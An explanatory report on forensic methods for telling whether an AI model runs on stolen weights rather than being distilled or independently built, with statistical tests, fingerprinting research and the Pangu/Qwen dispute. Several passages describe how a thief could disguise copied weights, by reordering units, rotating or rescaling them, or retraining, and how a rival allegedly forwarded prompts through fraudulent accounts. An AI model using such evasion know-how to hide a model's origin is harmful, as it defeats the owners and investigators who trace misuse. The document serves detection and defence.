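# Telling a stolen frontier AI model in use apart from independent development or distillation

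## The accusation and the explanations that compete with it

A company that builds large AI models may suspect that a competitor's product runs on a stolen copy of one of them. The competitor will usually answer that it trained its own model, or that at most it trained on answers any customer could have obtained from the company's model. A young technical field, often called model provenance or model fingerprinting, tries to decide between such accounts by looking for features that reveal where a model came from. This is hard because two models can resemble each other for several reasons, most of which involve no theft of the model. In this report, the "owner's model" is the accuser's and the "suspect model" is the competitor's.

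### Weights, and what it means to hold them

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Software splits the existing text into tokens, turns them into numbers, and combines these with a fixed set of other numbers, the weights, to calculate a score for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training produces the weights, which CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes as billions of numerical parameters that represent the model's knowledge.

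The programs that run a model mostly follow published designs, and the shapes of the weight arrays reveal much of the model's layout. So anyone who has the weights, a compatible program, the model's list of tokens and enough suitable chips can run the model for as long as they like, without its maker's knowledge. People already do this with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for download. Size is not much of an obstacle to copying either, since a trillion weights stored at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary consumer drive.

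A model's weights start as random values, called the initialization, which a program generates from a single number called the seed. Training repeatedly feeds the model text, compares its scores for the next token with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. The final weights depend on the initialization as well as on the text and its order, so two runs of the same recipe from different seeds can produce models that give similar answers but have different weights. Post-training, a later stage that shapes the model's behaviour and skills, usually starts from the final weights of the main training run.

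Someone who only queries a model gets none of these numbers, because the prompt goes to the owner's computers, which run the calculation and send back text. That text can still be very valuable, because a rival can train its own model on it. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* describes this method, called distillation, as training small models on the outputs of larger, more advanced ones to replicate their performance and behaviour. The model that supplies the outputs is called the teacher, and the model trained on them is called the student. The student has its own weights and must learn from examples whatever abilities it picks up from the teacher.

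The owner can also charge people who query its model, log their requests, refuse some of those requests and ban accounts. It has no such power over someone who holds a copy of the weights. That person can train the model further and remove its safeguards, as users of open-weight models do.

Thieves can steal a model in parts. Large models are commonly stored in many files across many machines, and several parties might each hold a part. Once someone assembles all the parts, the weights are the same as in a copy taken whole, so the same tests apply.

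Public debate often treats stealing a model and distilling one as the same act, so a headline about stolen AI may refer to either. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* describes the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill Representative Bill Huizenga proposed in 2026. The bill targets what its draft calls improper query-and-copy techniques, meaning distillation. Google has likewise described unauthorized distillation as effectively a form of intellectual property theft. Computer Weekly quotes the Google report alongside complaints that the same American developers trained on other people's books and articles without consent. Whether distillation counts as theft is a legal and moral question, but an investigator has to distinguish it from stealing a model because the two leave different traces.

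### The public record of stolen weights

Most public accusations so far concern the use of a model's outputs. American security agencies warned in September 2026 of distillation by six China-based firms, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party jointly reported that proxy networks and fraudulent accounts had harvested answers from American models. China has publicly rejected such claims.

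Theft of weights is much less well documented. At the end of September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to their weights, and for an account of their defences. *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report by Alper in French translation, contrasted the many reported cases of distillation with the few known cases of malicious actors stealing weights. The companies and the Chinese embassy did not immediately comment, and none of the five companies appears to have answered Khanna publicly by late November.

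There may be more thefts than the few known cases, because a company may not notice a theft, and one that does has commercial reasons to keep quiet. That is presumably why Khanna asked.

The closest thing to a confirmed theft since his letters happened at a supplier. Intruders broke into Fireworks AI, an American company that runs open-weight models for other businesses, twice in October 2026. According to the company's account in Greig (2026), *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, Fireworks discovered the first breach on 6 October. On 24 October attackers used a compromised cloud provider to reach its development machines and gained access to billing records, datasets and other AI-related data. Seyfferth (2026), in *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen*, and the Russian business outlet Инк specifically list model weights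 among the affected data. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, instead says the earlier breach involved partly built models.

Neither Инк nor UNN names the owners of those models. Given the company's business, they may well have been customers' private adaptations of open-weight models rather than a leading laboratory's flagship. Still, the breaches show that weights can leak from a firm that hosts them as well as from the firm that made them. If the weights later turned up under another name, somebody would have to recognize them.

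### Five explanations of a resemblance

If a suspect model resembles the owner's, the accusation is that it is **a copy of the stolen weights**. The thief may have left the copy untouched but has good reason to alter it, and a model made by altering existing weights is called a derivative. Common alterations are further training, merging (combining the weights of two or more models, such as by averaging), pruning (deleting weights that contribute little) and quantization (storing each weight with fewer digits to save memory). All of these change the weights, in some cases every one of them, so an exact comparison of files will catch only a thief who left the copy unaltered. The House Homeland Security Committee likewise observes that a company can adapt a model that anyone may lawfully download, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing its origin, and that tracing such derivatives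 is far harder than locating a piece of equipment.

**Distillation through the public service** is the explanation that a rival may partly admit. It requires no intrusion, though it may well breach the owner's terms of use. The rival need not even query the owner's model itself. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the Chinese company SenseTime trained on exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude bought from data vendors, who got them from intermediaries that logged their users' conversations. A company in that position could truthfully say that the purchased transcripts did not come from its own accounts, but its model would still show traces of the teacher model.

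Two models may also resemble each other because both descend from **a common source**. If both companies started from the same open-weight base model, their weights will be related, and a test can correctly detect that relation without showing whether either company stole from the other. This is a realistic possibility, since American companies including Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, deploy Chinese open-weight models (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). An owner that trained its model from random values and never published the weights can rule out a shared base, but it cannot as easily rule out shared training data. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) relays a claim by the South China Morning Post that the American company Thinking Machines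 used several other models, among them Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its model Inkling. Any other company that trained on text from Kimi K2.5 might end up with a model that shares some habits with Inkling, even if neither company had used the other's work.

**Independent development** is possible even when two models are strikingly similar. Laboratories read the same papers, collect much of the same public text and tune their models towards the same tests, and a correct answer to an arithmetic problem looks the same whichever model produced it. Similar strengths are therefore poor evidence of a model's origin.

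The last explanation is that the rival may be **forwarding prompts to the owner's own service** and passing off the answers as its model's work. Anthropic alleges that two Chinese developers did this. It claims that Moonshot AI relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and showed the answers to customers who believed they were using Moonshot's Kimi. It also claims that DeepSeek tagged requests that came in through certain coding tools and relayed a selection of them. The allegations rest on Anthropic's own investigation, which outsiders cannot check in full. If they are true, a customer who compared "Kimi" with Claude during those ten days could have found a perfect match without Moonshot having Claude's weights.

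An owner can test for forwarding by sending the suspect service a prompt that contains a long random string, then searching its own request logs for that string. Finding it is close to conclusive evidence of forwarding, but its absence is weaker evidence against forwarding, since the rival may forward only some requests or reword them first.

The explanations lead to different expectations, which hold for the plain case of each:

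| Explanation | The suspect model's weights | Its answers | Traces elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of stolen weights | The owner's numbers, or numbers altered from them | Nearly the same at first, less so after further training | Signs of an intrusion; no full training run at the rival |
| Distillation | Not derived from the owner's | Similar in style, skills and some mistakes | Heavy querying of the owner's service, or purchased transcripts |
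| Common base model | Related through the base | Similar, depending on later training | A public download and its licence |
| Common training data | Not related | Similar where the data overlap | The same material in both companies' datasets |
| Independent development | Not related | Alike where the task or standard methods lead there | A complete training history |
| Forwarding | Play no part in the forwarded answers | The owner's model's own | The same requests in the owner's logs |

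These explanations can overlap in real cases. Anthropic claims that Moonshot saved at least some of the forwarded exchanges and used them for training, which would make the forwarding a source of data for distillation. Xiaomi, according to Anthropic, replayed its customers' sessions through Claude to make training data but, as far as Anthropic could tell, did not serve Claude's answers to those customers. A thief could also use a stolen model privately to train a student model and release only the student. And the claim "we trained it ourselves" can be true of a distilled model and, on a generous reading of "trained", of one built on somebody else's base model.

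### What an investigator can see

How well an investigator can separate these explanations depends on their access to the suspect model. The best case is white-box access, where the investigator can read every weight because the rival has published them or a court has compelled it to hand them over. A comparison also needs the owner's weights, which a company with a closed model will not publish. The owner can run the test privately, but everyone else must then trust the result or find a neutral examiner.

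The weights a company publishes and the service it sells under the same name may not be the same model, as the forwarding allegations illustrate. Evidence about one applies to the other only once someone has shown that the service runs on those weights.

An investigator with black-box access can only send prompts and read the replies. Some services return log-probabilities with the text, usually for a handful of the most likely tokens. These are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens. If it gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9, the log-probability is about −0.105. A single reply with log-probabilities therefore contains many precise measurements of how likely the model is to produce particular tokens. If a service returns only text, the investigator must estimate these probabilities by repeating a prompt and counting the results. A thousand repetitions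 estimate a probability near one half only to within about three percentage points either way, and hidden instructions or filters may have altered the text before it arrives.

At the bottom of the scale, an investigator has no access to the model at all. A government or criminal group that stole a model might run it on its own machines and never offer it to anyone, and a company might use it only inside its research department. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) describes a surveillance platform in Mali whose builder used Claude to write the software but ran the finished system on local models on site, so banning his account did not affect it. Nothing suggests that those local models were stolen, but stolen models run the same way would be just as inaccessible. An investigator would have only indirect signs, such as records of an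 intrusion, purchases of chips, or abilities that the user should not have.

### Weighing a piece of evidence

It is tempting to ask whether a finding is "consistent with theft". Nearly everything is. The useful question is how much more probable the finding would be if the suspect model were stolen than if some other explanation were true, and the likelihood ratio puts a number on this. For a piece of evidence E, the ratio for theft against distillation is

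P(E | theft) / P(E | distillation),

where P(E | theft) means the probability of observing E if the model is stolen. A ratio of 30 favours theft strongly, a ratio of 1/30 counts as strongly against it, and a ratio of 1 leaves the matter where it was.

In an invented example, an investigator asks the suspect model for its name, and it gives the name of the owner's model. The probability of this answer would be 0.6 if the weights were stolen, 0.6 if the model were distilled from the owner's answers, and 0.02 if the rival had developed it independently. The likelihood ratio for theft against independent development is 30, which is strong evidence, but the ratio for theft against distillation is 1, so the answer does not help distinguish those two.

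Suppose the investigator initially gave theft a probability of 2 per cent, distillation 38 and independent development 60 (how to choose these starting figures is a separate problem). Multiplying each figure by the probability of the evidence under that explanation, then rescaling so they add up to 100, gives about 5 per cent for theft, 90 for distillation and 5 for independent development. An accuser could truthfully say that the probability of theft has more than doubled, but distillation is still nineteen times as probable as theft, just as it was before the test. Repeating the test would not change this ratio as long as theft and distillation predict the same results.

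To change that figure, the investigator needs a finding that theft would produce and distillation would not. A close match between the two models' weights would give a very large ratio favoring theft over distillation, because text from a public service does not contain the teacher's weights. The same match might give a ratio near 1 if the alternative explanation is that both models were built from the same open-weight base model.

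## Testing whether two sets of weights have a common origin

Even with white-box access, an investigator has to account for further training, which changes a copy's weights, and for the possibility that a thief has rearranged the weights throughout the model without changing any of its answers. A good test has to work despite both, and should come with an estimate of how often two unrelated models would look equally similar.

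### The hypothesis under test

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, treat the question as one of statistics. Write θ₁ for the owner's weights and θ₂ for the suspect's. The null hypothesis, meaning the innocent account that the evidence has to overcome, is

H₀: θ₁ ⊥ θ₂,

where ⊥ means that the two are statistically independent. Only the initialization counts as random here. The training text, its order, the learning rate and every other choice belong to a fixed procedure A that turns starting values into finished weights, so that θ₁ = A₁(θ₁⁰) and θ₂ = A₂(θ₂⁰). If the starting values θ₁⁰ and θ₂⁰ are independent, so are the finished weights.

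Under this definition, two models trained on identical text from different random starting weights are independent. Zhu and colleagues state explicitly that a student distilled from a teacher is also independent of it. Rejecting H₀ therefore rules out independent development, shared training data and ordinary distillation. A copy of stolen weights and a common base model both remain possible. Because the result is symmetric, it doesn't show which model came first, and the investigator has to establish that from dates and records.

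If two companies happened to run the same public training code with the same default seed, their models would start from the same random values, and H₀ would be false even though neither company had copied the other. The next section covers the traces that starting values leave.

### Why shuffling gives an exact p-value

Much of a language model consists of layers of hidden units. Each unit forms a weighted sum of the layer's inputs, applies a simple function to it, and adds a multiple of the result to the layer's output. Take an invented layer with two inputs and three units, where the simple function replaces any negative sum with zero:

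| Unit | Weight on first input | Weight on second input | Weight on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| C | −1 | 2 | −1 |

If both inputs are 1, the sums are 3, 2 and 1, and the output is 2·3 + 1·2 − 1·1 = 7. If the units are instead stored in the order C, A, B, and each unit's output weight moves with it, the output is −1·1 + 2·3 + 1·2, which is still 7. The two versions give the same output for any inputs, because the order of addition doesn't affect the total. But a program that compared the two files row by row would find a mismatch in every row, starting with (−1, 2) in place of (1, 2).

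The order of the units is thus an accident of the initialization, and the exact test exploits that. A standard initialization gives every order of the units the same probability, and standard training applies the same rule to every unit whatever its position. If the random values had come in a different order, training would have produced the same model with its units in that order:

π(A(θ⁰)) = A(π(θ⁰)),

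where π is any reordering. So when the suspect model is unrelated to the owner's, a shuffled copy of the owner's model is exactly as probable as the real one, and the real one should not resemble the suspect any more closely than the shuffled copies do. Making those copies costs almost nothing, whereas retraining the model to get fresh ones would cost as much as the original run.

The investigator picks some measure of difference φ, such as the distance between the two sets of weights, calculates it for the real pair, then shuffles the owner's model T times and calculates it again for each copy. With ties broken at random, the p-value is

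p = (1 + number of copies with φ(πₜ(θ₁), θ₂) < φ(θ₁, θ₂)) / (T + 1).

If the real pair is closer than all of 99 shuffled copies, p is 1/100. Under H₀, every rank is equally likely, so an investigator who acts only on p-values of 0.01 or less will make a false accusation in 1% of cases where the models are unrelated. This rate follows from the design of the test and doesn't have to be estimated from past models. The proof makes no assumptions about the suspect model, so the owner has to vouch only for how it trained its own.

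The same symmetry explains why distillation does not produce a positive result. A student learns from the teacher's answers, which are the same whatever order the teacher's units are in. The answers therefore carry no information about that order, so a student that starts from its own random weights cannot learn it.

Shuffling has a practical drawback, which is that a p-value of one in a billion would take a billion shuffles. Zhu and colleagues get round this by matching. For each layer they pair every hidden unit of one model with a unit of the other so that the total similarity of the pairs is as large as possible, where the similarity of two units is the cosine of the angle between their lists of weights (1 for lists that point the same way, 0 for unrelated directions). In a derivative, unit 1 should pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2 and so on, while for unrelated models the order that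 comes out is random. Spearman's rank correlation measures how close the order is to the original:

r = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (h(h² − 1)),

where h is the number of units and dᵢ is how many places unit i has moved. A standard formula turns r into a p-value for the layer. Since the layers of unrelated models give independent results, Fisher's method can then combine them: −2 Σ ln pₗ over L layers follows a known distribution (chi-squared with 2L degrees of freedom).

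Zhu and colleagues tried the tests on 21 open models that share the layout of Meta's Llama-7B and whose histories are public. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 are related, and all 69 had negligible p-values. Between Llama 2-7B and Code Llama, which Meta trained further from it, the p-value from matching was below about 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for 64-bit arithmetic to represent. Between Llama 2-7B and the original Llama-7B, which was trained separately, it was 0.60 when they matched weights and 0.25 when they matched the units' responses. Llemma, a mathematics model, was trained on another 750 billion tokens after Llama 2 (37.5 per cent of Llama 2's training), but was as easy to recognize as the others. The tests also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2-70B.

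Comparing outputs worked much less well on the same models. By a standard measure of the difference between next-token probabilities, Code Llama was further from its parent than two independently trained models were. Further training had changed its outputs a lot but left its units in the same positions.

### A suspect in disguise

A thief who knows about the exact test can defeat it in minutes by shuffling the hidden units after the last training step. The test would then miss the theft, though it would still rarely implicate an innocent company. The investigator has to undo the shuffle before running the test, and matching can do that too.

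Suppose that the thief stored the three units above in the order C, A, B and then trained the model a little further, so that their input weights drifted to (−0.5, 2.2), (1.5, 1.8) and (2.8, −1.5). The cosine similarities with the owner's units are:

| Suspect's unit | Owner's A | Owner's B | Owner's C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.77 | −0.52 | 0.97 |
| Second | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Third | −0.03 | 0.99 | −0.82 |

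There are six ways to pair the three units. Pairing them with C, A and B gives the highest total, 2.93, so the matching has recovered how the thief reordered the units. The next best pairing gives 2.16, and the order listed in the file gives only about 0.3.

That alone proves nothing, because some arrangement always comes out best, even for two unrelated layers. The evidence has to come from a second matching. In most current models each hidden unit has two lists of input weights, known as "gate" and "up", and the layer computes

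f(x) = D(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux),

where G and U hold the two lists for every unit, σ is the simple function, ⊙ multiplies the two results unit by unit, and D holds the output weights. A thief who reorders the rows of G has to reorder the rows of U in the same way, or the wrong numbers will meet in the multiplication and the model will break. Zhu and colleagues therefore feed the same text to both models, match the units once by their gate responses and once by their up responses, and calculate the rank correlation between the two orders that result. If the suspect is a shuffled derivative, both matchings recover the same shuffle. With three units they would agree by luck one time in six. A layer of Llama 3.1-8B has 14,336 units, and luck is out of the question.

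Convergence is harder to exclude. Unrelated models may learn some of the same features, so that a unit which responds to French text in one model resembles a French unit in the other in both its gate and its up responses. The two matchings would then agree without any copying. In *Matrix-Driven Instant Review*, Zhang (2025) warns of this for hidden units. Because of this possibility, the robust test, unlike the exact one, has no proof behind its p-values. Zhu and colleagues instead checked it by experiment. Its output was spread almost evenly between 0 and 1 over their 141 unrelated pairs, as a genuine p-value would be, and was practically zero for every related pair. This is good evidence for 7-billion-parameter models of the Llama 2 generation, but an expert witness for the rival would want to ask whether it carries over to two frontier models that have each been trained on tens of trillions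 of tokens of largely the same text.

The robust test also works on layers that have been replaced and retrained. Zhu and colleagues took Vicuna, a derivative of Llama 2-7B, and replaced its hidden layers one at a time with randomly initialized ones, which they trained for 10,000 steps to imitate the originals. Surprisingly, even the replaced layers still matched Llama 2. This suggests that imitating a single layer closely enough determines its units. A student that imitates only a whole model's final answers has much less information to learn from. The test also works between models of different sizes. For Llama 3.2-3B, which Meta has said it made by pruning Llama 3.1-8B, the test could identify which blocks of the larger model each block of the smaller one came from.

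### What survives rotation and rescaling

The simplest way to disguise stolen weights is to reorder them. A thief can also rotate the list of several thousand numbers that a model passes between its layers for each token, which mixes the entries much as turning the axes of a map mixes its coordinates. The model's answers stay the same as long as the thief applies the opposite rotation in every matrix that reads from the list. Zhang shows that this works even though most current models rescale the list, treated as a vector, to a standard length at each layer, because rotation doesn't change a vector's length.

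A thief can rescale the weights in the attention layers, which let a model draw on earlier tokens. These layers multiply a "query" calculated from one token by a "key" calculated from another to set how much the first token draws on the second. Doubling all the query weights and halving all the key weights leaves every product unchanged. The thief can use a different factor in each layer.

One response is to compare only quantities that these operations leave alone. A matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches its inputs along its main directions, do not change under reordering or rotation, and a uniform rescaling multiplies all of them by the same number. Another such quantity is centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which several recent fingerprints rely on. Let F be a table with a row for each item (a piece of text, for example) and a column for each feature that the model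 computes from it. The product K = FFᵀ records how similar every item is to every other from that model's point of view. After centering K by subtracting its averages, and doing the same with K′ for the second model,

CKA = ⟨K, K′⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖K′‖),

which is 1 when the two models have the same pattern of similarities. *AttnDiff* (2026), which describes a fingerprint built on CKA, includes a proof that the value does not depend on the order of the features, on any rotation of them, or on an overall scale. Stretching some features more than others does change it.

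| Feature | After reordering | After rotation | After uniform rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between weights, entry by entry | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Standard deviation of a matrix's entries | Same | Nearly the same | Multiplied by the factor |
| Singular values | Same | Same | Multiplied by the factor |
| CKA | Same | Same | Same |

Ordinary CKA has a serious flaw as a test of common origin, because it can give unrelated models high similarity scores. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that unrelated representations can reach a CKA of 0.976 when the comparison uses 200 items and 8,192 features. When features far outnumber items, random features make every item about equally unlike every other, so the two models' similarity tables look alike even though neither contains a pattern. For n items and d random features, the expected CKA is close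 to d/(n + d), which here is 8192/8392, or 0.976. REEF, a well-known fingerprint, also compares models on 200 items. Zhang found that it gave similarities above 0.8 between early layers of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which Alibaba trained separately, and suggested that heavily trained models come to represent text in similar ways. That may be part of the explanation, but the small sample alone could produce such scores. A corrected formula, known as unbiased or debiased CKA, removes the small-sample effect.

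### Undoing the disguise: linear assignment and AWM

The other response is to find out what the thief did and reverse it. Pairing the two models' units for the greatest total similarity is a linear assignment problem, which exact algorithms can solve in time that grows with the cube of the number of units. Zhang gives a time of about an hour on an ordinary processor for a case with 18,432 units.

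*AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines the two responses. According to PaperNotes' *AWM*, a third-party summary, the method begins with the embedding matrix, which holds each token's initial list of numbers. Both models have entries for common words and characters, so the investigator can match those rows and use a linear assignment over the columns to recover any reordering and any change of sign. This also lines up the rows of the query and key matrices, which unbiased CKA can then compare regardless of how the thief may have rotated their columns. The rows must be lined up first because CKA ignores the order of the features (the columns) but requires the items (the rows) to correspond.

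Zeng and colleagues tested the method on 60 pairs of related models and 90 pairs of unrelated ones. The related pairs covered six kinds of change: supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers), extended training on more text, reinforcement learning, the addition of other media such as images, pruning, and upcycling. Upcycling turns an ordinary model into a mixture of experts, which has several alternative versions of its hidden layers and uses only some of them for each token. The method classified all 150 pairs correctly, and each comparison took less than 30 seconds on a consumer graphics card. According to PaperNotes, the longest further training among the pairs was 5.5 trillion tokens.

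The measured error rate after heavy further training, pruning or upcycling is therefore zero in each case, but the samples are small. Finding no errors in 90 unrelated pairs is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 per cent. The 60 related pairs cover six kinds of change, an average of ten pairs each, and a method that missed one pruned model in ten would still have about a one in three chance of identifying all ten. *Who Built This Model?* (2026), an independent comparison of fingerprints, supports the false-alarm result, with AWM scores close to zero for models of separate origin. Honest developers also make these six kinds of change, so the tests show how well the method copes with ordinary adaptation. They are weaker evidence of how well it would cope with a thief who knows how the method works.

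Zhang's method starts from the embeddings as well but solves for a rotation first. If the suspect's embeddings E′ are the owner's embeddings E after a rotation and some drift, then the rotation that brings the two closest together, Ũ, can be read off from the product E′ᵀE by a standard matrix operation. Zhang then looks for the reordering P that comes nearest to this rotation and measures the agreement by the trace c = Tr(PŨᵀ), a sum with one term for each of the n numbers in a token's embedding. For a pure reordering c equals n. The p-value is roughly

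p ≤ n! · exp(−c²/2),

where the exponential is the probability that a random rotation would agree this well with one particular reordering, and the factor n! pays for having picked the best of all n! reorderings. If the thief applied a general rotation, no reordering will fit, this first step will find nothing, and the investigator has to carry Ũ over to the attention layers and look for agreement there.

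The values that come out are absurdly small, since models have billions of weights and even a faint inherited pattern repeats across them:

| What happened to the earlier model | Pair | p-value in Zhang's test |
|---|---|---|
| Extended further training | Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B | 10⁻¹³⁸⁴⁵⁴⁵ |
| Pruning, then further training | Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-1B | 10⁻⁶⁹¹⁸ |
| Upcycling | Qwen1.5-1.8B and Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 10⁻³⁶¹⁰⁴⁹ |
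| No known relation | DeepSeek-V3-Base and Kimi-K2-Instruct | Not significant |

These exponents should not be taken literally, because Zhang concedes that rounding errors could make the true p-values much larger. More fundamentally, the formula assumes that every rotation is equally probable for unrelated models, and Zhang proves this only when one of the two embedding matrices is random, as it is before training. Common training algorithms treat all orders of the dimensions alike, but not all rotations of them, because they adjust each weight's step size separately. The exact test of Zhu and colleagues requires only that all orders be treated alike. Zhang's unrelated pairs do come out as not significant, so the method seems to separate models well even if its p-values are not calibrated.

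A small experiment supports the claim that the test responds to weights and not to training text. Zhang trained four models of 291 million parameters, one for each combination of two seeds and two datasets. Models trained from the same seed on different text showed a clear relation, while models trained from different seeds on the same text showed none. Zhang suspects that further training at a high learning rate, especially of the embeddings, might erase the signal, but did not try it. A thief who tried this would risk damaging the model.

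### Pangu and Qwen

In the summer of 2025, these methods were used in a public dispute in China. On 30 June Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters, which it said it had trained from scratch on its own Ascend chips. On 4 July a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub claiming that Huawei had built the model by upcycling Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 14B. Alibaba had published that model's weights, so the dispute was over whether Huawei had told the truth about its model's origin, not whether it had broken in to get the weights.

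*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) compares models using a simple statistic, the standard deviation of the entries in each attention matrix. Yoon and colleagues calculate σₗᴹ = std(Mₗ) for each layer l and each matrix type M (query, key, value and output), which gives four series per model with one value per layer. They rescale each series to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, stretch the shorter one if the models differ in depth, and calculate the correlation between the two models' series for each matrix type. For Pangu and Qwen, the correlations were 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for the keys, 0.939 for the values and 0.973 for the outputs, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs among the twelve models they examined fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and pairs within Alibaba's own Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9.

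Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the charge the next day, saying that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", as quoted in Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). The accusers had also pointed to the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group" in Huawei's published code, as zhangxinyue (2025) reported for the business outlet TMTPost. Huawei replied that the model referenced other open-source code in line with the relevant standards, according to Yicai's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Companies often reuse published code, so the copyright line is only weak evidence about how Huawei obtained its weights.

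The statistic was weak evidence for such a serious accusation. It reduces a matrix with millions of entries to one number, then compares the shapes of two curves with a few dozen points each. Neighbouring layers tend to have similar values, so the points are far from independent, and any two curves that rise steadily with depth will correlate strongly even if the models are unrelated. Yoon and colleagues did show that known derivatives keep their parent's curve, including Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which Alibaba itself had made by upcycling. But an accusation depends on how often unrelated models share a curve, and twelve models are too few to estimate that.

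A later comparison, *Who Built This Model?*, found that the standard-deviation fingerprint "saturates at high values" for models of independent origin, while AWM and an older weight fingerprint, HuRef, stay near zero on the same models. Yoon and colleagues had reported values of 0.3 to 0.7 for most pairs, and the choice of models may account for the difference. Either way, a correlation of 0.927 cannot show by itself that Huawei reused Qwen's weights. The fingerprint would also be easy to evade, because multiplying each layer's query weights by a different factor and dividing its key weights by the same factor would reshape both curves without changing the model's answers.

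HonestAGI's analysis soon disappeared from GitHub, though The Decoder noted that an archived copy remained. According to zhangxinyue, its unnamed author claimed to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica. The accuser's reliability hardly matters in this dispute, unlike in most, because both models were open and anyone could download them and run a better test.

In August 2025, Zhang, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, compared Huawei's model with Qwen-2.5 14B. The models use different token lists, so Zhang compared the embeddings of the 101,486 tokens they share. The trace was 3,862 out of a possible 5,120, the number of values Qwen-2.5 14B gives each token. For unrelated models of that width, Zhang's upper bound on the probability of such a trace falls below 1 only once the trace passes about 280. The reported p-value is 10⁻³²²²³⁷³. If the rounding problem is as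 bad as Zhang fears and the true trace is only half as large, the formula would still give about 10⁻⁷⁹³⁰⁰⁰. The attention layers and the shared hidden layers showed the same relation, so Huawei's team could not have produced the match by borrowing Qwen's embeddings alone.

Zhang also describes the recovered relation as nearly a permutation matrix, which appears as scattered dots when plotted, and treats the case as one of "comprehensive obfuscation". The same plot for the openly upcycled Qwen1.5-MoE shows a diagonal line, because upcycling and further training leave the dimensions in their original order. If the order in Pangu is scrambled, a person or a program rearranged it after copying. Concealment is the obvious reason to do that, though an outsider cannot rule out a technical one, such as a conversion step for Huawei's chips. The scrambling also makes a shared random seed an unlikely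 explanation for the match, since two models that began from the same random values would match in the original order.

On this evidence, HonestAGI was very probably right about Pangu, although its own statistic could not establish this. Zhang's test is symmetric, so Zhang inferred the direction of copying from the release dates. Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE about nine months after Alibaba released Qwen-2.5 14B. Zhang's paper is a single-author analysis, and it would be better if someone else ran AWM or the exact test of Zhu and colleagues on the same pair. But both sets of weights were public, and Huawei, which has its own training records and a strong reason to publish a rebuttal, was better placed than anyone to find a mistake in the paper.

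## Traces of the random starting values

Zhang could only infer the origin of Pangu's weights from their resemblance to Qwen's. A more direct method is to look for traces of the random values that a model's weights held before training. These values can help show where a model came from, because companies that use the same design, training text and training program still start from different values unless they also use the same seed. Later changes to the weights can blur the traces.

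The record is also easy to keep. A program produces the starting values with a pseudorandom generator, a formula that turns the seed into a long sequence of numbers that look random but are the same every time. An owner that keeps the seed, the program and a note of the chips it ran on can regenerate billions of starting values and compare them with a suspect model's weights.

### Preferences that a model has before training

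*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports that an untrained model gives some tokens probabilities orders of magnitude higher than others, whatever random text it receives. As an input passes through the layers, the lists of numbers for different tokens shift towards a common direction, which depends on the seed. This happens partly because the simple function in the hidden layers treats positive and negative sums differently, so its results do not average out to zero. The model scores each possible next token by multiplying the final list by that token's output weights. Tokens whose random output weights lie close to the common direction therefore score highly for almost any input, and a different seed favours different tokens.

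Tong, Wang and colleagues turned these preferences into a fingerprint in *SeedPrints* (ICLR 2026). They gave an untrained Llama 2-type model 10,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens each, and found that about a fifth of the vocabulary accounted for its choice of next token on 80 per cent of them. Training soon overrides these preferences, since a useful model has to predict real text. But before training, some of the random inputs made a given token slightly more likely than others did, and the trained model retains a faint trace of that ordering of the inputs.

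A rank correlation can detect the trace. Kendall's tau takes every pair of inputs, checks whether both models put the pair in the same order, and calculates

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs.

The average rank correlation between the untrained model and its later versions was only about 0.006, but it levelled off during training instead of fading to zero. If the measure was Kendall's tau, the two models would order 50.3 per cent of input pairs the same way, compared with 50 per cent by chance. With 10,000 inputs, the tau for a single token in two unrelated models typically differs from zero by 0.0067, so one token is not enough to detect a correlation of 0.006. Averaging over 100 tokens would reduce the typical error to about 0.00067 if the tokens behaved independently, which would make the correlation easy to detect.

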